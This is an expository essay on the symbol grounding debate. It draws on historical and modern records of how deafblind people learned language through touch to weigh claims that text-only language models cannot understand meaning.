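# Meaning without perception: what deafblind language learning shows about text-only language models

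## The claim that meaning needs the senses, and how deafblind cases test it

Symbol grounding is the question of how words, or the internal states of a machine, come to be about anything. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all work on it, and it became a public argument once large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of writing, began to produce fluent prose. Many researchers hold that such a program cannot understand its own words because it has never seen, touched or used the things they stand for. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2023) traces this view to Aquinas, who held that everything in the intellect was first in the senses, and to Hume, who derived all simple ideas from impressions. Plato and Descartes held the opposite view.

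Deafblind people have little or no useful sight and hearing, yet some have learned language. The condition may be congenital (present from birth) or come later through illness, injury or age. Touch, smell, taste and bodily sensation usually remain. Helen Keller and Laura Bridgman, the best-known deafblind pupils, both lost their sight and hearing in early childhood and learned English through their hands. If understanding a language required sight or hearing, they should have failed. It is harder to say whether their success has any bearing on language models, because that depends on which claim about meaning is in dispute.

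### What a text-only model is

A text-only model is a language model trained without images, sound or bodily action. It is first trained to predict the next piece of text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes this procedure for models such as GPT-3, which were trained on hundreds of billions of words. Software splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors of the tokens so far to give every possible next token a probability. The training procedure then compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable in that context. For example, if the text is "she put the kettle on the stove", the adjustment makes "stove"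 more probable after "she put the kettle on the" and "giraffe" less probable.

After enough repetitions, tokens that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. The vector for "tea" is close to the one for "coffee", although the model has no sensory experience of either drink. Distributional information is what one can learn about a word from the words around it.

A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. They then train it on preferences: people or other models compare several answers, and training makes the favoured kind more likely. The human raters can see and hear, but the model receives only text and a score from them.

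The leading models of 2026 take images as well as text, so text-only models are now mostly used for research. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that one common way to add images is to train on pictures with their captions until a picture and a fitting caption get nearby vectors. Text-only models are still useful because anything they get right about the colour of a banana, for example, was learned from words alone.

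### Three arguments

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but a set of rules in English tells him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he returns "answers". The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, though he understands stories in English. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, and concluded that running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding. His immediate target was software from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which could answer questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant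 had eaten his burnt hamburger.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) treated the Chinese room as one example of a wider problem and added another, in which someone has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more meaningless strings. A person who already had another language and some knowledge of the world might manage it, much as cryptologists decipher ancient scripts. Someone learning Chinese as a first language could not, and Harnad thought that a machine working purely on symbols was in the same position. His solution was perception. A system needs internal copies of the shapes that things project onto its sensory surfaces, and learned detectors for the features that distinguish a horse from a mule or a donkey. The names of such categories are then tied to something other than words, and can be used to define further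 words.

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes an argument directly about language models. Bender and Koller call the observable side of language, its sounds and marks, "form". They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. This relation is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intention that a speaker can use *e* to convey. Understanding is getting from *e* to *i*. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is superb at finding statistical patterns, and in time it cuts the cable and impersonates one of the pair. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can get by with "Cool idea,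 great job!" Then a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it cannot connect the word "stick" with actual sticks.

These arguments are still taught. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains the Chinese room and Harnad's problem and concludes that text, like other symbols, is ungrounded.

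### Four claims that share one word

"Ungrounded" can mean several things. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five uses of "grounding" in the literature, some of them quite remote from this debate, such as the common ground that two people build up in conversation. Two of the five cause most of the trouble. Sensorimotor grounding is a link between a word and what its user has perceived or done: "football" has it for anyone whose grasp of the word draws on kicking a ball or hearing one struck. Referential grounding is whatever makes a word be about a particular thing in the world, as "Paris" is about Paris. It is easy to slide from the lack of sensorimotor grounding to the lack of everything else. At least four separate claims are in play:

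1. Nothing without senses can understand.
2. Meaning cannot be learned from text alone.
3. Words without sensory contact do not refer.
4. Without the relevant sense, one understands words for sensory things only in part.

Claim 1 concerns what a thinker must have. According to Chalmers's version, thinking requires having had the capacity to sense at some time, so a person who loses her senses at forty can still think. If language models have no senses, it follows that they do not think. Whether they have senses depends on what counts as one. Chalmers accepts any one of three marks: input from outside, felt experience, or picture-like representation. By that standard incoming text is itself a sense, and claim 1 does not exclude language models. Anyone who wants it to exclude them has to require more than input, and if they require felt experience, the dispute becomes one about consciousness.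 Searle's argument does not support claim 1. He held that connecting his Chinese room to a camera and motors would add no understanding, so his objection was to programs and had little to do with missing senses.

Claim 2 concerns learning. It could be true even if claim 1 were false, since a being that came into existence already able to do arithmetic would think without senses and without having learned anything from text. Bender and Koller defend claim 2 with a comparison from programming. They describe a model that is trained on all the Java code published on GitHub, but never shown a program's inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program. They agree that the request is unfair, and that is their point, because the training data lacks what the task needs. Their argument covers only systems trained just to predict strings, so it arguably doesn't apply to training on people's preferences.

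In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues made a similar argument based on the field's practice. They ranked what a learner might have access to in five levels: a curated collection of texts, the whole internet, perception, bodily action, and social life. One of their examples was whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. They thought a model with the internet's text might learn that oranges and baseballs both roll, but would miss how each one feels and gives when squeezed.

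Harnad's version of claim 2 leaves more room for words than it first seems to. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) distinguishes direct grounding, where one learns a word by dealing with the things it names, from indirect grounding, where one learns it from other words. A castaway on an island of mushrooms can learn which ones are safe by painful trial and error, or a companion who already knows can tell her, provided she knows what the words for the telltale features refer to. Indirect grounding can extend a vocabulary greatly. Harnad and his colleagues found that about 1,000 well-chosen words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary, though he warns against assuming that a child learns language like that. But he argues that some words must first be grounded directly: "Grounding cannot be indirect all the way down." A text-only model has no directly grounded words, so in his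 view it has no indirect grounding either, however well its definitions may serve a human reader who has grounding.

Claim 3 concerns whether words are about anything. Chalmers sees no reason why a system whose only input is language could not refer to things as people do. People can think about Barack Obama after reading about him in a newspaper, and the name reaches them through a chain of speakers that began with him. On this view, the octopus's failure to pick out the coconut from a row of objects does not show that its word "coconut" is about nothing.

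Claim 4 is much more modest, and Chalmers accepts something close to it while rejecting claims 1 and 3. His example is Mary, who in a well-known thought experiment has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She can use the word "red" knowledgeably. She relies on other speakers who know the colour better, which philosophers call deference, and she may also know structural facts, such as that red is nearer to orange than to green. But on this view her grasp of the word is incomplete because she has never seen red.

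### What a human case can refute

One person who understands without a particular sense is enough to refute the claim that understanding requires it. A deafblind woman who reads novels refutes the claim that understanding needs sight or hearing, but not the claim that it needs at least one sense, because she can still feel with her hands. The cases therefore have to be ordered by which senses are missing.

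| Case | What is missing | What remains | What real understanding would refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born blind | Sight | Hearing, touch, smell, taste, movement, ordinary speech from birth | That understanding needs sight |
| Deafblind after infancy | Sight and hearing since the loss | Touch, smell, taste, movement, and any effects of early sight, hearing and speech | That it needs continuing sight or hearing |
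| Deafblind from birth | Sight and hearing throughout | Touch, smell, taste, movement | That it needs sight or hearing at any time |
| No senses at all | All perception | No channel for language either | Claim 1 (no known human case) |
| Text-only model | All perception except text input, and all bodily action | Text, in quantities no person could read | Claim 2, and claim 1 if text is not a sense |

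The human test of claim 1 would be a person without any working senses from birth, including bodily senses. Chalmers knows of no such person and thinks it very likely that one would never develop the ability to think. He also points out that Keller was far from such a case, since she kept touch, smell, taste and bodily sensation and was not born deafblind. The rows that do have human cases also need care, because "deafblind" covers people with some remaining sight or hearing, and a little of either, or a year or two of both, might help a lot in learning language.

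A deafblind child's failure to acquire language is weaker evidence than a success. The missing senses may be the cause, but so may an illness that also damaged the brain, or the lack of anyone who knew how to teach the child. Even if every human needed the senses to grasp meaning, machines might not. Chalmers notes that Aristotle and Aquinas thought humans need the senses to think but angels do not.

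A text-only model also differs from a deafblind person in more than its lack of senses. It lacks a human brain, with whatever evolution has built into it, and it is trained on vastly more language than any child hears. The first difference would make understanding harder to acquire and the second would make it easier, and nobody knows how they balance out. Hardly anyone doubts that Keller understood language, so her case can be used to test what understanding requires. But whether a model understands anything is itself in dispute, so it can't be used as a counterexample to the claim that meaning needs the senses.

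Human cases are more informative when examined word by word. The same deafblind person may have learned "spoon" with a spoon in her hand and "purple" entirely from what other people told her. Someone blind from birth learns colour words through language, but perceives much else through other senses. Colour words therefore allow a fairly direct test of claims 3 and 4, and a test of claim 2 for particular words. Harnad would describe "purple" as indirectly grounded in words like "spoon", so the test does not refute him. It can put limits on the bottom layer of directly grounded words he insists on, including how small that layer can be and whether touch and movement are enough to supply it.

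## How deafblind pupils were taught language through touch

The teacher of a deafblind child who has no words yet has to start from something the child can perceive, usually by touch. Records of such lessons therefore show fairly closely what Harnad's bottom layer of directly grounded words looked like in real cases. They also show pupils learning a word's form and its meaning separately, though most children learn the two together. Pupils could often produce the form of a word, such as the finger positions for "key", well before it was a word for them. It had become one when they could do more than copy it, for example by picking out the right object after someone else spelled its name or by asking for something that was not in their hands.

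### Laura Bridgman's labels

Laura Bridgman came to the Perkins Institution for the Blind in Boston in October 1837, aged seven. An illness at two had taken her sight and hearing. Samuel Gridley Howe, the doctor who ran the school, reported that it had also destroyed most of her sense of smell and dulled her taste, so she had to learn nearly everything through touch. Before she arrived, she had explored her parents' house with her hands and had learned to sew and knit by following her mother around and feeling her arms as she worked. Asa Tenney, a hired man on the farm, had begun to teach her signs.

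Howe's reports became famous through Charles Dickens, who copied long passages into his *American Notes*. The Soviet psychologist Meshcheryakov (1974), in *Awakening to Life*, draws on them for a critical history of deafblind education. Howe saw two ways to begin. He could extend the natural signs Bridgman already had, with one sign for each thing, or he could teach her letters, from which she could build a name for anything. He expected signs to be easy and of little use, and letters to be hard and very useful, and he chose letters. But he began with whole words, because a single letter stands for nothing. The lessons went roughly like this:

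1. Howe stuck labels with raised letters on a key, a spoon, a knife and other everyday things. Bridgman felt them and noticed that the lines on one label differed from the lines on another.
2. He gave her the labels separately from the objects. She learned to put each label on the right object, and her teacher let her know when she was wrong.
3. He split the labels into single letters. At first a teacher's hands put the letters together into a name, and later Bridgman did it herself.
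4. She spelled the names of things that were not within reach. Someone then gave her the thing, or she went and found it.
5. She learned the finger alphabet, feeling the letters on her teacher's hand and making them with her own.

She could have completed the first three steps without understanding that a label names anything, by matching a label to a spoon as one matches a lid to a jar. Howe compared this stage, which took many weeks, to teaching tricks to a clever dog. He thought he could almost identify the later moment when "the truth began to flash upon her" that she could make a sign for whatever was in her mind and show it to another mind.

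Meshcheryakov thinks there was no such moment. He argues that Howe believed in an immortal soul waiting for a word to wake it, and that this belief shaped how Howe read his own painstaking record. Meshcheryakov was also defending a theory, a Marxist one in which social activity builds the mind, but the lessons give him some support. Step 4 is the first that can't be done just by matching by feel, because there is no object to match, but it grew out of step 3 through small additions.

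Howe tried a shortcut with a later pupil, Oliver Caswell, who had seen, heard and spoken until he caught scarlet fever at three. He skipped the labels and began with fingerspelling. With Bridgman helping, he placed the boy's hand on a key and then made the letters for it. Caswell held Howe's fingers with one hand, copied them with the other, and laughed when he got it right. The boy learned more than six letters in half an hour, but Howe saw that he was only copying and that he treated touching the key as part of the game. After many repetitions with a few small objects, Caswell began to pick up the right one when Howe spelled its name. This is better evidence of a form becoming a word than the flash of understanding Howe reported in Bridgman, because here Howe describes what the pupil did instead of making claims about his soul.

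### Helen Keller and the well house

Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing through an illness at nineteen months. By the age of six she had many home signs, gestures she had worked out to communicate with the people around her. She pulled someone towards her for "come", pushed them for "go away", and asked for bread by acting out slicing it. Meshcheryakov gives much of the credit to Martha Washington, the cook's daughter, who was three years older than Helen. The two girls spent their days kneading dough, grinding coffee and hunting for guinea-fowl eggs, which they could hardly have done together without signs. Keller also noticed that other people talked with their mouths. She would stand between two of them, touch their lips, copy the movements with her own, and fly into a rage when nothing happened.

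Anne Sullivan, a twenty-year-old graduate of Perkins, reached the Kellers' home in Alabama on 3 March 1887. She had lived alongside Bridgman and studied Howe's notes. She put a doll in Keller's arms and spelled "doll" into her palm, and soon did the same with cake. Keller quickly copied the spellings, and she noticed that cake tended to follow certain finger movements. But Sullivan wrote that month that Keller had no idea how to use the words, or that everything had a name.

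The best-known episode in deafblind education took place on 5 April, after Keller had kept confusing two words. Her autobiography, *The Story of My Life* (1903), gives the words as "mug" and "water". Sullivan's letter, written that day, gives them as "mug" and "milk", and adds that Keller acted out drinking whenever she spelled either one. The mistake was sensible, because the mug, the milk and the drinking always occurred together, and the spelling did not show which part of the event each word named.

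Sullivan took Keller to the well house and had her hold a mug under the spout. As cold water ran over one of Keller's hands, Sullivan spelled "water" into the other. Keller dropped the mug, stood still, and spelled the word several times herself. Then she asked for the names of the ground, the pump and the trellis, and finally for Sullivan's name. Keller learned about thirty new words in the next few hours.

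Sullivan's letters make it hard to believe the usual story of Keller's awakening, which *The Meshcheryakov Experiment* (Bakhurst and Padden, 1991) describes as a sleeping mind waking at the instant it grasps that a sign can stand for something. Sullivan listed the words Keller knew on 31 March, and "water" was already among them. She marked four others, "eye", "finger", "toe" and "head", as names Keller had asked for. On the morning of 5 April, the day of the supposed awakening, Keller had asked for the name of water while washing, by pointing to it and patting Sullivan's hand. She had also kept a sound for water, "wah-wah", from before her illness.

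Keller was already asking for names before the episode at the pump. There, she probably began to apply the idea that things have names more widely. The pump involved no milk or drinking, so she could separate "water" from the rest of the event, and she went on to ask about everything within reach. The philosopher William Rapaport has since used the episode in a reply to Searle's Chinese room argument.

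Five days later Sullivan gave up fixed lessons. She had been teaching new words from noon to one, but Keller remembered words better when they came up on a walk or in play. Keller also still preferred her own gestures for getting what she wanted. Sullivan had been watching Keller's fifteen-month-old cousin, who could point to her ear or shut the door on request but did not yet say any of the words. She decided to "talk into her hand as we talk into the baby's ears". From then on she spelled whole sentences to Keller all day, and added gestures and Keller's home signs when spelling was not enough.

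Sullivan's letters and reports give a rough count of the words Keller knew by date. On 31 March, four weeks after Sullivan arrived, Keller knew eighteen nouns and three verbs. She learned eight more words on 1 April and about thirty on the day of the pump. By 24 April she knew more than a hundred, and by the end of August 625. Learning clearly sped up, but the pump and the new way of teaching came too close together for the counts to separate their effects. The counts are also a teacher's tallies rather than test scores. Sullivan interpreted them cautiously. When she spelled that Keller should get her hat and they would go for a walk, Keller obeyed at once, but Sullivan thought that "hat" and "walk" alone would have worked as well.

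When Sullivan conversed with Keller by spelling into her hand, she used many words that Keller did not yet know. Keller had to work out their meanings from the situation and from the other words in the sentence, so this is probably when distributional information could first help her. Meshcheryakov objects that repeating sentences to a child who does not understand them produces empty phrases. He thinks it worked with Keller because she had already spent years handling the things the sentences were about. Sullivan's practice fits his view rather well, since much of what she spelled was about chicks, frogs, wild flowers and other things that Keller was touching at the time.

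### Kåta's syllables and speech felt on the face

In 1890 Keller heard from one of Bridgman's former teachers, Mary Swift Lamson, that a deafblind girl in Norway had learned to speak aloud. The girl, Ragnhild Kåta, had lost her sight, hearing, taste and smell at the age of three and lived at home without teaching until she was fourteen. Meshcheryakov repeats a report that she would sit in one spot all day, groaning now and then, and would stamp, roar and scratch if anyone came up to her. Her teacher, Elias Hofgaard, ran a school that taught deaf children to speak. He taught Kåta to articulate syllables before he gave them any meanings.

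Kåta could feel each syllable directly in her own mouth and throat, but it was still not a word to her. To learn a first word, a pupil needs contact with the thing the word stands for, and feeling the word's form does not provide that. For the same reason, a language model given its text as photographs of printed pages would not have seen a stick as a result. The early drill evidently did Kåta no lasting harm, because according to the same report she developed faster than the average deafblind child once her teaching began.

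Keller started speech lessons soon after hearing about this pupil, but in the opposite order, learning words before speech. After three years of spelled words, she could use each new sound in words she already understood.

The best-known way of following speech by touch is the Tadoma method. The American teacher Sophia Alcorn developed it in the early twentieth century, and it is named after two of her pupils, Tad Chapman and Oma Simpson. The deafblind person rests a thumb lightly on the speaker's lips and spreads the fingers over the cheek, jaw and throat. The thumb picks up lip movements and puffs of air, and the fingers pick up jaw movements and the vibration of the voice. In "pat" and "bat", for example, the lips close and open in much the same way, but the air comes out harder for "p" and the throat starts to vibrate sooner for "b". The tongue is mostly out of reach, so the listener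 has to work out many sounds from weaker cues and context.

Pupils can also learn to talk this way, by feeling a sound on the teacher's face and then trying to reproduce it on their own face. Using Tadoma does not determine when a sound becomes a word for the pupil. A teacher could use it to drill syllables, as Hofgaard did with Kåta, or to chat about whatever the child is holding, as Sullivan did by fingerspelling.

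### Spoon, gesture and word at Zagorsk

Bridgman and Keller already knew many household objects and some signs when their teachers began working with them, but many of the children Meshcheryakov worked with knew neither. He had learned his methods from Ivan Sokolyansky, who had taught deafblind children in Ukraine. From 1963 he applied them at a home for deafblind children in Zagorsk, near Moscow. Parents who wrote to him had often tried the finger alphabet or Braille, usually without success. He told them to start with eating, washing and getting dressed.

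He thought that an object means nothing to such a child until it does something for her. New pupils, he reports, would drop a pencil or a box of matches without feeling it over, but they would closely examine a teat that usually gave milk if someone had blocked it. So he began with the child's need for food. Nina H., a four-year-old who had lost her sight and hearing after meningitis in infancy, cried and clenched her teeth when anyone tried to feed her. Her teacher poured the first spoonful into her mouth, then held back the second until she took hold of the food with her upper lip. Later the spoon only touched her lips, and she had to lean forward and suck the food in. In time her hand followed the adult's hand as it carried the spoon, so that she could eventually carry it herself.

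Meshcheryakov describes a handover in which the adult's share of the action falls from one to zero as the child's rises from zero to one. The two shares must always add up to one, because an unfinished action brings no food and the child will stop trying.

Communication starts partway through this handover. As Bakhurst and Padden explain, a child who can do part of a task gets stuck on the difficult parts, so she and the adult have to coordinate. The first movement of an action is enough for them to do this. Raising a cupped hand to the mouth, as one does to drink, comes to mean "drink", and moving the hands up from the ankles to the waist comes to mean "put on your trousers". The child then has to learn that she can make the gesture without completing the action. The teachers spelled Russian words into her palm only after she had learned this, first alongside the gestures and later in place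 of them.

Meshcheryakov follows several pupils through these stages. Lena G., who was born deaf and with cataracts in both eyes, came to the home when she was nearly two. By the end of her second year there, she had about thirty signs for daily routines and toys. Around then she began to feel other people's hands as they spelled to each other, and tried out finger movements in another child's palm. Meshcheryakov concludes that she knew this was conversation, although she could still spell only a few initial letters.

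A year later she knew about ninety signs, and her teachers were mixing signs and spelled words, so that in "go walk" one word was spelled and the other signed. She could spell "doll", "ball", "tea", "give" and "soup", and she often asked someone to show her the spelled name of a thing. She then spent the summer at home, where nobody worked with her, and forgot almost all the spelled words, but she soon relearned them.

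Pupils learned gestures much faster than spelling. Zana S. arrived at ten and a half knowing no signs. She learned the sign for the lavatory on her first day and began to understand those for eating, sleeping and dressing a week later. Her first spelled word, her own name, took four months. This gap is unsurprising, because the sign for drinking looks and feels like drinking, whereas the letters of a word don't resemble what it names.

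At first, teachers tied even written language to actions. After a snowball fight, for instance, a teacher wrote a few sentences about it in Braille. The pupils read them, acted out each one, and then copied the text.

These records need some caution because many of the pupils had some sight or hearing left. Lena gained partial sight in one eye from an operation at three and a half, and Zana could see a little. Julia V., who was totally blind and deaf after an illness at two and a half, is a better example of learning by touch. She went from signs to fingerspelling and Braille, and each year she read about a hundred graded texts and wrote about as many compositions. But her conversation lagged well behind her writing, which Meshcheryakov attributes to her growing up and studying away from other children.

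The theory behind the programme is less well supported than the teaching. The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov, a friend of Meshcheryakov, presented the Zagorsk pupils as proof that nothing in the human mind is innate. Bakhurst and Padden reply that inborn abilities could also explain the results, if deafblindness had held those abilities back until teaching released them. They also point out that three of the four pupils who graduated from Moscow University in 1977 had not been deafblind from birth or infancy.

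### What was present when a form became a word

The teachers disagreed on most points of method, including whether to begin with letters, syllables, sentences or objects such as spoons. Yet all of them had pupils who could copy a form well without meaning anything by it, and practice at copying did not turn the form into a word. Caswell copied with his fingers, Kåta with her mouth, and Keller with her lips years before she had a teacher.

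In the recorded cases, when a pupil first understood what a sign meant, the pupil already knew the thing by hand and another person was taking part. Bridgman spelled the name of an absent object, and someone gave it to her. Water ran over one of Keller's hands while Sullivan spelled the word into the other. At Zagorsk, the gesture was part of an action that the child and adult were already doing together.

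Need seems to have helped pupils learn, but the need was not always physical. Nina was motivated by hunger. Marie Heurtin, a French girl deafblind from birth, learned her first sign when a nun took away her favourite pocket knife and gave it back only after she made the sign for it. Keller, by contrast, only wanted to know what the trellis was called.

This evidence is too weak to rank the methods, because the pupils differed in when they lost their sight and hearing, how much they had left, and how many signs they had before lessons began. Keller, Sullivan's pupil, learned fastest, but she was also one of the best prepared. The cases show that touch and movement can be enough to supply Harnad's bottom layer for people who have lost their sight and hearing, even with smell and taste mostly gone, as in Bridgman's case, or gone entirely, as in Kåta's. A pupil could also start building on that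 layer herself while it was still small, as Keller did when she asked for the names of things with a vocabulary of about twenty words. The cases can't show that first words have to be learned through contact with things, since no teacher had any other way to begin.

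## How far deafblind people mastered language, and who did not

After lessons with Anne Sullivan, Helen Keller earned a university degree and wrote a dozen books. She is famous partly because she is so unusual, and much of what people know about her comes from her teachers and admirers. Researchers have since tested other deafblind people, who range from adults whose English compares well with a hearing person's to adults who reached their twenties with no language. Differences in how much sight and hearing they lacked explain only part of that range.

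### English learned by hand

The best results come from MIT, where engineers and speech scientists wanted to build devices that would let touch replace hearing. By 1982 they had tested people who followed speech by Tadoma, placing a hand on the speaker's face and neck. In *Communications Biophysics*, a progress report from MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, they explained that they hoped to show that language can be received through the skin at a reasonable speed, and to learn how to design an artificial system that did the same. This work required experienced rather than typical users.

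Reed, a member of the group, summarised its findings in *The implications of the tadoma method of speechreading for spoken language processing* (1996). The people studied had become deafblind in early childhood, some at around eighteen months. They could understand speech at slow to normal speeds with reasonable accuracy, and many listeners could understand them. Their command of English was extensive and in many areas compared well with that of hearing people. The same research programme included Carol Chomsky's 1986 study of the language abilities of three deafblind subjects.

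A hearing child of eighteen months understands a fair number of words but has hardly begun to combine them. People who lost their sight and hearing at that age must therefore have learned nearly all their grammar afterwards, mainly through touch. Research on them is stronger evidence than Keller's books because the researchers set out to measure their subjects' abilities and had no stake in any one pupil's reputation.

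People can know a language well and still have trouble following speech, as hearing people do when they miss consonants on a bad telephone line. The MIT group studied the mistakes that Tadoma users made with individual speech sounds and concluded that many happened because the listener's hand can't feel the speaker's tongue. So they built a device that sensed where the tongue touched the roof of the mouth and passed the pattern on to the listener's skin. If the group was right, the errors came more from a poor signal than from gaps in the users' English.

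Experienced users could talk with strangers as well as friends, and could notice a speaker's accent. In *See What I'm Saying* (2010), the psychologist Lawrence Rosenblum describes an interview with one of them, Rick Joy, then in his late sixties. Joy told him men were easier to follow than women and children, because low voices vibrate more noticeably, and that thick beards got in the way. Joy followed the questions with his hand and joked about the answers. His own speech was harder to understand, and his mother was there to help.

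Spelling into the hand is slower than talking. Reed, Delhorne and Durlach (1990), in *Study of the Tactual and Visual Reception of Fingerspelling*, found that experienced deafblind people received two to six letters a second with excellent accuracy. At five letters to a word, that is roughly 25 to 70 words a minute, compared with 150 or more in ordinary conversation. The speller's fingers seem to set the limit, since sighted deaf people could read fingerspelling from a speeded-up videotape much faster than anyone can form the letters.

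A child who learns English this way gets fewer words in each hour of conversation than a hearing child does, and she overhears nothing. Deafblind learners, including those who mastered English, have therefore had much less distributional information than other children, and vastly less than a language model.

### Two people who started late

Julia Brace of Connecticut already spoke English when she lost her sight and hearing to typhus at the age of five. She gradually stopped speaking and used home signs with her parents. In June 1825, at 17, she entered the asylum for the deaf in Hartford. She received little formal teaching there, but she learned to sign by touch from the deaf pupils and staff. She made friends and enemies, sewed, and nursed the sick. In 1842 Samuel Gridley Howe, encouraged by his success with Laura Bridgman, brought her to Perkins to teach her English. Brace, then 34,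 preferred to sign, and she returned to Hartford after a year.

Unlike Bridgman, Brace failed to learn English, but she had only a single year to do it and already had a way of talking to everyone she knew. At Hartford she had joined a community whose members all signed, which Bridgman never had the chance to do. Nobody tested Brace's signing, so it is impossible to say how much grammar it had.

A young man known as Carl started with much less. *The Acquisition of a First Language in a Blind-Deaf Adult* (Rees, Kruger and colleagues, 1974) describes his arrival at a national centre for deafblind people in New York in September 1970, aged nineteen. He had caught meningitis at three months and had never been to school. His mother communicated with him through simple gestures and by showing him what to do. He was profoundly deaf but could see a little with his right eye, well enough to recognise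 pictures. The staff thought him robot-like. He followed directions but started nothing himself, and he had tantrums when his routine changed.

For two years almost nothing worked. Carl learned four signs, for "airplane", "boy", "girl" and "shoe", and used them only in lessons. Surgeons partly restored the hearing in his left ear in 1971, and he got a hearing aid the following summer, but by February 1973 he still did not respond to sound. This outcome is common. Moallem (2011) notes in *Articulatory Feature Encoding and Sensorimotor Training for Tactually Supplemented Speech Reception* that adults who were deaf before they acquired language usually do not learn to understand speech even with cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly.

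In September 1972, the centre began intensive lessons in signed English, and Carl learned about forty signs in the first week. By February he could make 72 signs correctly when shown the matching pictures, but he did not use them to ask for anything or to greet anyone.

The next step was to show him what signs are for. Two instructors sat with him at a table. One leafed through a book he liked, the other tapped her on the shoulder and signed "Book please", and she handed it over. They passed the book back and forth like this, then encouraged Carl to ask for it too. On the third day he signed "Book please" before anyone had shown him. Later an instructor asked him to write his name without giving him a pencil, and he asked for one. The change over the next four months was large:

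| Carl's language | February 1973 | June 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Different signs used unprompted outside lessons | None | 38 |
| Longest combinations in lessons | Single signs | Four signs, as in "yellow book on table" |
| Longest combinations outside lessons | None | Two signs, such as "shoe broken" |
| Printed words he could read | None | 42 |

Carl also began to tease his instructors, pretending not to know what they wanted and then pulling it out of his pocket. When a blind man got on the bus home without his coat, Carl told an instructor, who sent Carl to tell the man. Carl took the man's hand and made the sign for "coat" on his body, and the two went back into the centre to fetch it.

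Rees and colleagues compare Carl's progress with the theory that nobody can acquire a first language after the early teens. He clearly acquired part of one, but it is uncertain whether he could have acquired the rest. Villwock and Grin (2022) report in *Somatosensory processing in deaf and deafblind individuals* that, in deaf people, a very late start can permanently impair complex sentence structure but affects word meanings much less. Carl's two-sign combinations fit that pattern, but he had been learning quickly for only nine months, and the meningitis may have damaged his brain as well as his eyes and ears.

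Carl's case also shows that having some sight is not enough to learn language. He could see pictures and people's hands but had no language at twenty-one. Some of the people Reed studied lost both sight and hearing as toddlers and still learned to speak English.

### Deafblind from birth

Most people who are deafblind from birth or soon after do not acquire a full language, spoken or signed. Costain and Rose advise on the support of such people in Norway and Australia. *Bodily-sensory modalities are linguistic modalities* (Costain and Rose, 2026) describes a group that needs round-the-clock care and communicates through a mixture of touch, gesture, objects and a few signs. In their experience, signs are often the least favoured of these.

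Specialists define congenital deafblindness partly by its effect on language, so this group's outcomes don't by themselves show that language needs early sight or hearing. Costain and Rose count someone as congenitally deafblind if the losses appear in the first year and are severe enough to keep language development from beginning. This definition excludes a child with similar losses who picked up language anyway. It also excludes Keller, who fell ill at nineteen months, but includes Carl.

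Very few people in the group are totally blind and totally deaf, and most have other disabilities. Some can't move their fingers freely, which makes signing hard. Others have fairly good eyes or ears, but their brains can't process the signals. *Development, Wellbeing, and Lifelong Learning in Individuals With a Dual Sensory Loss* (Janssen, Hartshorne and Wittich, 2021) gives the most common cause of congenital deafblindness as CHARGE syndrome. This genetic condition can also affect the heart, breathing and balance. Outcomes vary a good deal even among people with CHARGE. Janssen and colleagues describe a 23-year-old man with the syndrome who told his life story in collages and gave more space to animals and his community than to his condition.

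According to Costain and Rose, the few existing surveys have not found that the children with the least sight and hearing are the furthest behind. One would expect that pattern if missing senses were the main obstacle. This is weak evidence, because there is no standard test for deafblind children and a crude measure could easily miss a real effect. Still, it does not support the view that missing senses explain everything.

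Poor access to language may explain much more. A deaf child with signing parents sees signs all day, whereas a deafblind child gets only the language that someone puts into her hands. Costain and Rose say most of the group get so little support that they are in effect deprived of language. Few people know how to talk with them. *Participation experiences of people with deafblindness or dual sensory loss* (Jaiswal, Aldersey and colleagues, 2018) cites a deafblind woman who said that some people were willing to help her but couldn't, because they did not know how to communicate.

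Training a deafblind child's partner can change how the two interact. In one of the studies that Janssen and colleagues summarise, a mother learned to imitate her three-year-old daughter's movements by touch during play, and the two became more emotionally responsive to each other. Another study rated eight children and their partners on things like paying attention to the same object and naming it. Research on congenital deafblindness mostly deals with these early steps, which are a long way from grammar, whereas the MIT group could compare its subjects' English with a hearing person's.

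A few people have gone much further. After learning her first sign, Marie Heurtin went on to read and write Braille. Meshcheryakov's pupil Lena also did well, but she had some sight in one eye by the time she could spell whole words.

### The four Moscow graduates

Four Zagorsk pupils, Sergei Sirotkin, Natalia Korneeva, Yuri Lerner and Alexander Suvorov, studied psychology at Moscow State University and graduated. Ilyenkov, who had followed their education closely, argued that a deafblind child has no mind at all until other people build one through shared activity. In his view, teachers had formed the minds of these four graduates from nothing. Meshcheryakov had similarly called the instruction of the deafblind "the moulding of the human mind".

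The argument works only if the pupils began with nothing. After Ilyenkov died in 1979, critics, notably the philosopher David Dubrovsky, objected that they had not. Suvorov lost his sight at about three and his hearing at about nine, so he had learned Russian by ear, as blind children do, years before he needed to feel it in his palm. Two of the other three had not been deafblind from infancy either.

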